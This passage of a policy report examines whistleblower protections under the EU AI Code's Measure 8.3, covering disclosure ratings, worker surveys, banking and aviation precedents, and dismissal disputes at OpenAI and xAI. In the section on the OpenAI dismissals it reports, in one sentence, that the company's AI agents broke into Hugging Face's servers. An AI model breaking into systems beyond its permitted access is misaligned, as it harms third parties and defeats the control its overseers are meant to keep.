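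AIWI's campaign, which has more than 35 signatories of its own, has a narrower focus on how much a company has made public, which it divides into three levels. At level 0 a company discloses that it has a policy and perhaps gives a contact address. At level 1 it publishes the policy itself, with details such as who qualifies for protection and how investigations work. At level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

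All six companies in the campaign's original table had reached level 0, only OpenAI had reached level 1, and none had reached level 2. Anthropic improved its position in December by publishing its partial policy. It has come closest to level 2, having informally shared some figures on the use of its system in a review with METR and committed to monitoring and to internal and external reviews.

The scale measures openness, as AIWI stresses, so a company could reach level 1 with a bad policy. It is also fairly generous. AIWI's description of level 1 includes a clear statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, but its review found no such language in OpenAI's policy. Still, the scale suits indicator 6 well, because anyone can check whether a policy has been published.

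The Future of Life Institute's index is much broader. A panel of independent experts grades companies from A+ to F in several domains, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In 2025 the index treated the transparency of a whistleblower policy and its quality as separate indicators, so a company could earn some credit for a good policy that it kept private. But the panel had to rely on the company's description of such a policy.

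The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave no company more than a C+ overall. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral and xAI both received failing grades, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

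The index has covered whistleblowing under governance and accountability, a domain that also includes matters such as corporate structure, so the domain's grades are only a rough guide to how a company treats whistleblowers. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of the summer edition, the best grade in that domain was a B, and four of the nine companies got an F. Axios also reported the Institute's broader finding that companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, which is a reason to check the date on any policy before relying on it.

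### What remains out of sight

The table shows each large signatory's public position. An unpublished policy may still be a good one.

| Signatory | Whistleblower policy | What is known about its contents | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public since October 2024; new version January 2026 | Covers lawful dangers as well as breaches; bans retaliation but excludes "performance management"; allows reports to outside authorities without naming the AI Office; anonymous line | Public summary for the Code and SB 53 omits Measure 8.3 and whistleblowing |
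| Anthropic | Partly public since December 2025 | Covers breaches of the RSP; bans retaliation; anonymous channel; limits on non-disparagement clauses in the RSP | Compliance framework public since December 2025; the promises to staff are in the voluntary RSP |
| Google | Assessors disagree about how much is public | General ban on retaliation in its code of conduct | Public; third version September 2025 |
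| Microsoft | Not rated by AIWI's campaign | General ban on retaliation in its code of conduct | Public by December 2025 |
| Amazon | Not rated by AIWI's campaign | General ban on retaliation in its code of conduct | Public by December 2025 |
| xAI | Not public in January 2026 | Applies only to employees, according to xAI | Public since August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Not public in full in December 2025 | Must meet French law | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |

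The annual notice in indicator 6 is the simplest promise to keep, but it is one of the hardest for an outsider to check because it would normally be an email or a page on an internal site. Californian law may produce better records, because a developer that chooses to send its covered employees a yearly written notice must have each of them acknowledge it. The AI Office could ask a signatory for equivalent records in Europe, and a current employee could search her inbox for the notice.

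Staff surveys are also private. The policies don't show what employees have signed, and a clause in an employment contract could weaken a promise such as OpenAI's ban on retaliation.

Retaliation usually becomes public only when someone sues or talks to a journalist, so a company with no known cases may treat people well or may have settled confidentially. The AI Office has the full Frameworks, which could show whether any signatory has made non-retaliation part of what it must implement under the Code.

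## Is there evidence that such promises protect people who speak up?

No published study has measured whether Measure 8.3 protects workers, and after 16 months there may be too few cases to study. The available evidence is indirect and consists of surveys of AI workers, research on reporting systems in other industries, and the record of AI companies' earlier promises. There are also public disputes at two signatories, xAI and OpenAI, over whether they dismissed people for raising safety concerns.

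### The case for a culture measure

A ban on retaliation does little good if engineers stay silent for other reasons, such as expecting managers to ignore a warning or not knowing where to send it. Indicators 4 and 5 address this problem by covering whether people know, trust and use the reporting channels.

Most whistleblowers seem to raise concerns within their organisation first. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the problem internally, according to SEC data cited in *Call on AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Award recipients are a select group, since their information led to successful enforcement, but there is no obvious reason why AI engineers would behave very differently.

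Critics can answer that the value of a good risk culture is no reason to demote the ban on retaliation, because the drafters could have kept both. Their third draft included a measure on risk culture and a separate ban on retaliation.

The culture approach also avoids duplicating the Directive. This benefits a researcher in Dublin, who already has legal protection and could be confused by a competing text, but not an engineer in San Francisco, whom the Directive does not protect.

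Companies also differ in which reporting channels suit them, but it's hard to think of one that needs to be free to punish people for writing to a regulator. In a small lab, colleagues could probably guess who on a team of six wrote an anonymous report, so an outside channel may work best. At a company the size of Amazon, a report has to get past several layers of management. A detailed commitment on channels might have suited one of them badly. Defenders would do better to argue that a flat ban on retaliation would draw the AI Office into individual employment disputes, which it has neither the staff nor the experience to settle.

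### The case against

A company can leave out an example without announcing it or giving a reason. The AI Office sees the company's full Framework and can ask why it has no commitment against retaliation, but a worker who can't see the Framework still doesn't know whether her employer has made that commitment.

Culture is also hard to audit, partly because the company runs the surveys and produces most of the other evidence. A ban on retaliation is hard to audit too, since someone has to prove why a manager dismissed an employee, but an investigator looking into one dismissal can at least identify the relevant emails and request them.

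The objection that matters most to workers is that they can't predict what will happen if their employer finds out they wrote to the AI Office. No law gives them certainty, and under the Directive a court may have to decide whether a worker's belief was reasonable. But workers can read the legal test before they report, and a lawyer can estimate their chances. Under Measure 8.3, they would have to guess how the Office would weigh a dismissal against staff surveys they have never seen.

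On the arguments alone, the defenders have the better case on channels and the critics on retaliation.

### What AI workers say

In a Movchan Agency survey, reported by Mousicos in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting, the process by which staff gradually earn their shares.

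The 82% figure is a poor measure of how often people stay silent about systemic risk, because an engineer who didn't object to an exaggerated accuracy claim counts the same as one who didn't mention a dangerous test result. It also covers "AI workers", a much wider group than the staff of the companies that build the largest models.

Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. The Code's Indicator 7 covers retaliation "in any form", which should include cancelling an employee's shares, but it can't stop other companies from quietly deciding not to hire the employee.

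AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of the leading AI companies. According to *Call on AI Companies*, many didn't know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably less satisfied than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. An annual notice might still help workers who are uncomfortable asking about the procedures, because they wouldn't have to reveal their interest to get the information.

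A more systematic survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta is under way. AIWI designed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover awareness, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels people use. These topics are close to those of indicator 4, but the survey comes from outside the companies.

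The survey's privacy safeguards limit what its results can show. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI checks that people work at these companies partly by asking trivia that only insiders should know. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare or rank companies. The results may show whether staff across the industry trust their reporting channels, but the AI Office couldn't use them to judge a particular signatory.

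Insiders' behavior is also evidence. AIWI has documented the cases of six people who raised concerns at AI and large technology companies, and it found that over the past year anonymous reporting through journalists had far outpaced public disclosure. Some insiders may have gone to journalists because they thought the press more effective. But if many did so anonymously because they feared being identified, they had little confidence in promises of non-retaliation, and indicator 7 may not cover the route they used.

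### Do well-used channels make a difference?

The largest relevant study comes from outside AI. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from a provider of reporting systems, so the study mostly compares heavy users of those systems with light users.

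U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes in its summary of the findings that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and that the amounts were smaller. In an earlier version of the analysis, companies whose use of their reporting system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

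This supports indicator 5, which treats active use of internal channels as a good sign. A regulator might otherwise see 40 reports at one company and none at another and investigate the first. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the same researchers argue that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems and instead reflect management's efforts to deal with problems early. Some executives told them that their goal was to have no reports. In a 2018 article on the website of NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, the researchers point out that this is easy to achieve if staff don't know about the system or don't feel comfortable using it. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

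But the study does not show that the reports caused the better results. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes the researchers as saying that companies with weaker governance and internal controls used their systems less. Those companies might have ended up in court more often regardless of what their staff reported. The reports also concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. Investigators can often establish what happened in such cases, but a warning that a model's safeguards are too weak is harder to resolve.

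A more important limitation for workers is that the study measured what happened to companies, not to the people who reported. A company could act on every report, avoid lawsuits and still quietly push those people out. The study is good evidence that regulators should care whether people use the channels, but it can't show that using them is safe.

A reporting channel may even create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common, according to *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*. This 2023 laboratory study tested such systems when punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. Participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers, so the result may not carry over to an AI company. It is still a reason to take seriously the second half of indicator 5, which is about acting appropriately on reports.

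### Where the law already forbade retaliation

Even a legal ban on retaliation doesn't guarantee protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibited listed American companies from retaliating against employees who reported fraud. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial government agency stage and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge.

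Some of those claims were presumably weak, and a win rate leaves out people who settled. But many failed because the decision-makers read the law's limits strictly and found that it didn't cover the employee, the employer or the report. Indicator 7 also has several limits on what it covers, which should worry anyone relying on it. Restoring the third draft's ban would have helped workers only if the AI Office had read it broadly and had time to enforce it.

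### How banks and airlines do it

Banking offers the best evidence that culture can be audited. The Dutch central bank has employed psychologists for more than a decade to examine behaviour and culture at the institutions it supervises. They read internal documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings. A supervisor who watches a board discuss a risk can see whether anyone contradicts the chief executive, which is hard to learn from a written policy.

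The AI Office has no comparable tradition and can't compel employees to give interviews, but it could ask for survey questions as well as results, or request the minutes of a few release decisions.

British bank regulators are interested in banks' culture, but they also impose specific duties. Since 2016, large banks have had to appoint a senior "whistleblowers' champion", tell British staff about the regulators' own whistleblowing services, and inform the regulator if they lose an employment tribunal case to a whistleblower. An outsider can check whether a bank has done each of these without judging its culture. Indicator 6 has no equivalent of the duty to tell staff about the regulators' services, and nothing in Measure 8.3 resembles the duty to report lost tribunal cases.

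The regulators have also punished an individual. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 and required the bank to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing. He never identified the author, so nobody had to prove that the author had suffered. The case depended on rules about the conduct of senior bankers, and the AI Act has no similar rules for model providers' executives.

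European aviation law also combines a culture of open reporting with clear rules against retaliation. Regulation 376/2014 promotes a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes, including their own, without punishment unless they acted wilfully or with serious disregard for an obvious risk. It forbids employers to penalise people for what they report, requires airlines to adopt internal rules on this, and lets staff complain to a national body if their employer breaks the rules. Aviation has an advantage over AI, because pilots and engineers mostly report events that have already happened.

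### How AI companies kept earlier promises

The closest precedent for the Code is a set of eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, none of which was about whistleblowers. Seven companies signed in July and eight more companies in September. They promised to make products safe before release, secure their models and earn public trust, and intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

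*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and most companies scored zero.

A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it didn't disclose what it had done, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their security work. The same problem affects the annual notice in indicator 6. OpenAI's high score isn't evidence of how it treats staff either, because the rubric followed commitments that didn't cover treatment of staff.

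Wording also mattered in the 2023 White House commitments. The first version applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company could have argued that its existing models were not covered. The White House changed the scope for the companies that signed in September. Vague or narrow wording lets a company claim to have kept a promise while doing very little, and the examples in Measure 8.3 could allow the same.

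More recent findings are not reassuring. The Future of Life Institute reported in summer 2026 that companies had weakened important safety commitments. That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), one of the accord's four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for such an evaluator.

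### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

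Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate how, in July, its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to Koch, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

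OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan notes that the company was not more specific. Koch and his co-authors treat the case as proof that self-policing fails, but they campaign for whistleblowers. Without seeing the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

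Even if the researchers are right, indicator 7 would probably not cover them, because METR is a private non-profit organisation, not a competent authority. The gap is awkward because the Safety and Security chapter itself relies on independent evaluators for many models, and evaluators need staff who will talk to them frankly. A company could punish an employee for being too frank with an evaluator and still say it had never retaliated against anyone for informing a regulator.

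The rest of the measure is more useful in this case. The researchers said in their letter that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If that is true, OpenAI has a problem with its risk culture, whatever its reasons for the dismissals. If the dismissals were justified, the ban on retaliation would not reveal that fear, but an anonymous survey of the safety teams might, particularly if OpenAI could compare it with one from before October. The AI Office could ask for both surveys.

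Fear can also spread among staff when nobody can establish why a colleague was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January was retaliation, and that this in itself is a warning to the remaining staff.

### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Kim's lawsuit gives the most detailed public account of alleged retaliation at a signatory. xAI dismissed him on 15 September 2025, about six weeks after model providers' duties began. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in California on 9 June, he had warned colleagues and managers since December 2024 that Grok lacked safeguards. He feared it could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and he later sent the legal department a report he had written on racial bias in the model.

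Kim says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim says he called Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, who told him there was no basis for dismissing him and later said that Ba had repeatedly changed the reason. Shifting explanations can be strong evidence of retaliation, but this is Kim's report of what Hendrycks told him. Hendrycks also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president the week before Kim sued. Claims Journal reported the appointment without mentioning Hendrycks's connection to the center. xAI did not immediately respond to the allegations.

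One paragraph of the complaint alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU rules required, and that Elon Musk had to intervene. If true, this could matter to the AI Office regardless of why xAI dismissed Kim. The complaint does not allege that Kim reported the episode to the Office.

None of Kim's five legal claims is based on the Code. His warnings about biological weapons concerned a systemic risk, but he raised them only inside xAI, so indicator 7 doesn't expressly cover him. Indicators 2 and 5 fit his allegations much better. According to the complaint, Ba answered warnings by saying "AI safety is useless", and most of the safety team left after Kim's dismissal. A regulator who established those facts would have good reason to doubt that xAI had promoted a healthy risk culture.

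### Why no case involves the AI Office

None of these people say they lost their jobs for reporting to the AI Office, and no such case is publicly known. The lack of known cases doesn't show that signatories have kept the promise in indicator 7, because few people may have used the Office's whistleblower tool. The tool is barely a year old, and for most of that time its users had no clear legal protection.

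People who did speak up may have stayed anonymous, and an employer can't easily punish someone it hasn't identified. A worker who complains publicly of retaliation also has to reveal that she made a report, which she may not want to do if she is looking for another job in a small industry.

The AI Office could make the silence easier to interpret by publishing how many reports it receives about providers of systemic-risk models and how many of the people who sent them later complained of retaliation. Combined totals for all providers would probably show whether people are using the route, without helping any company identify who had reported.
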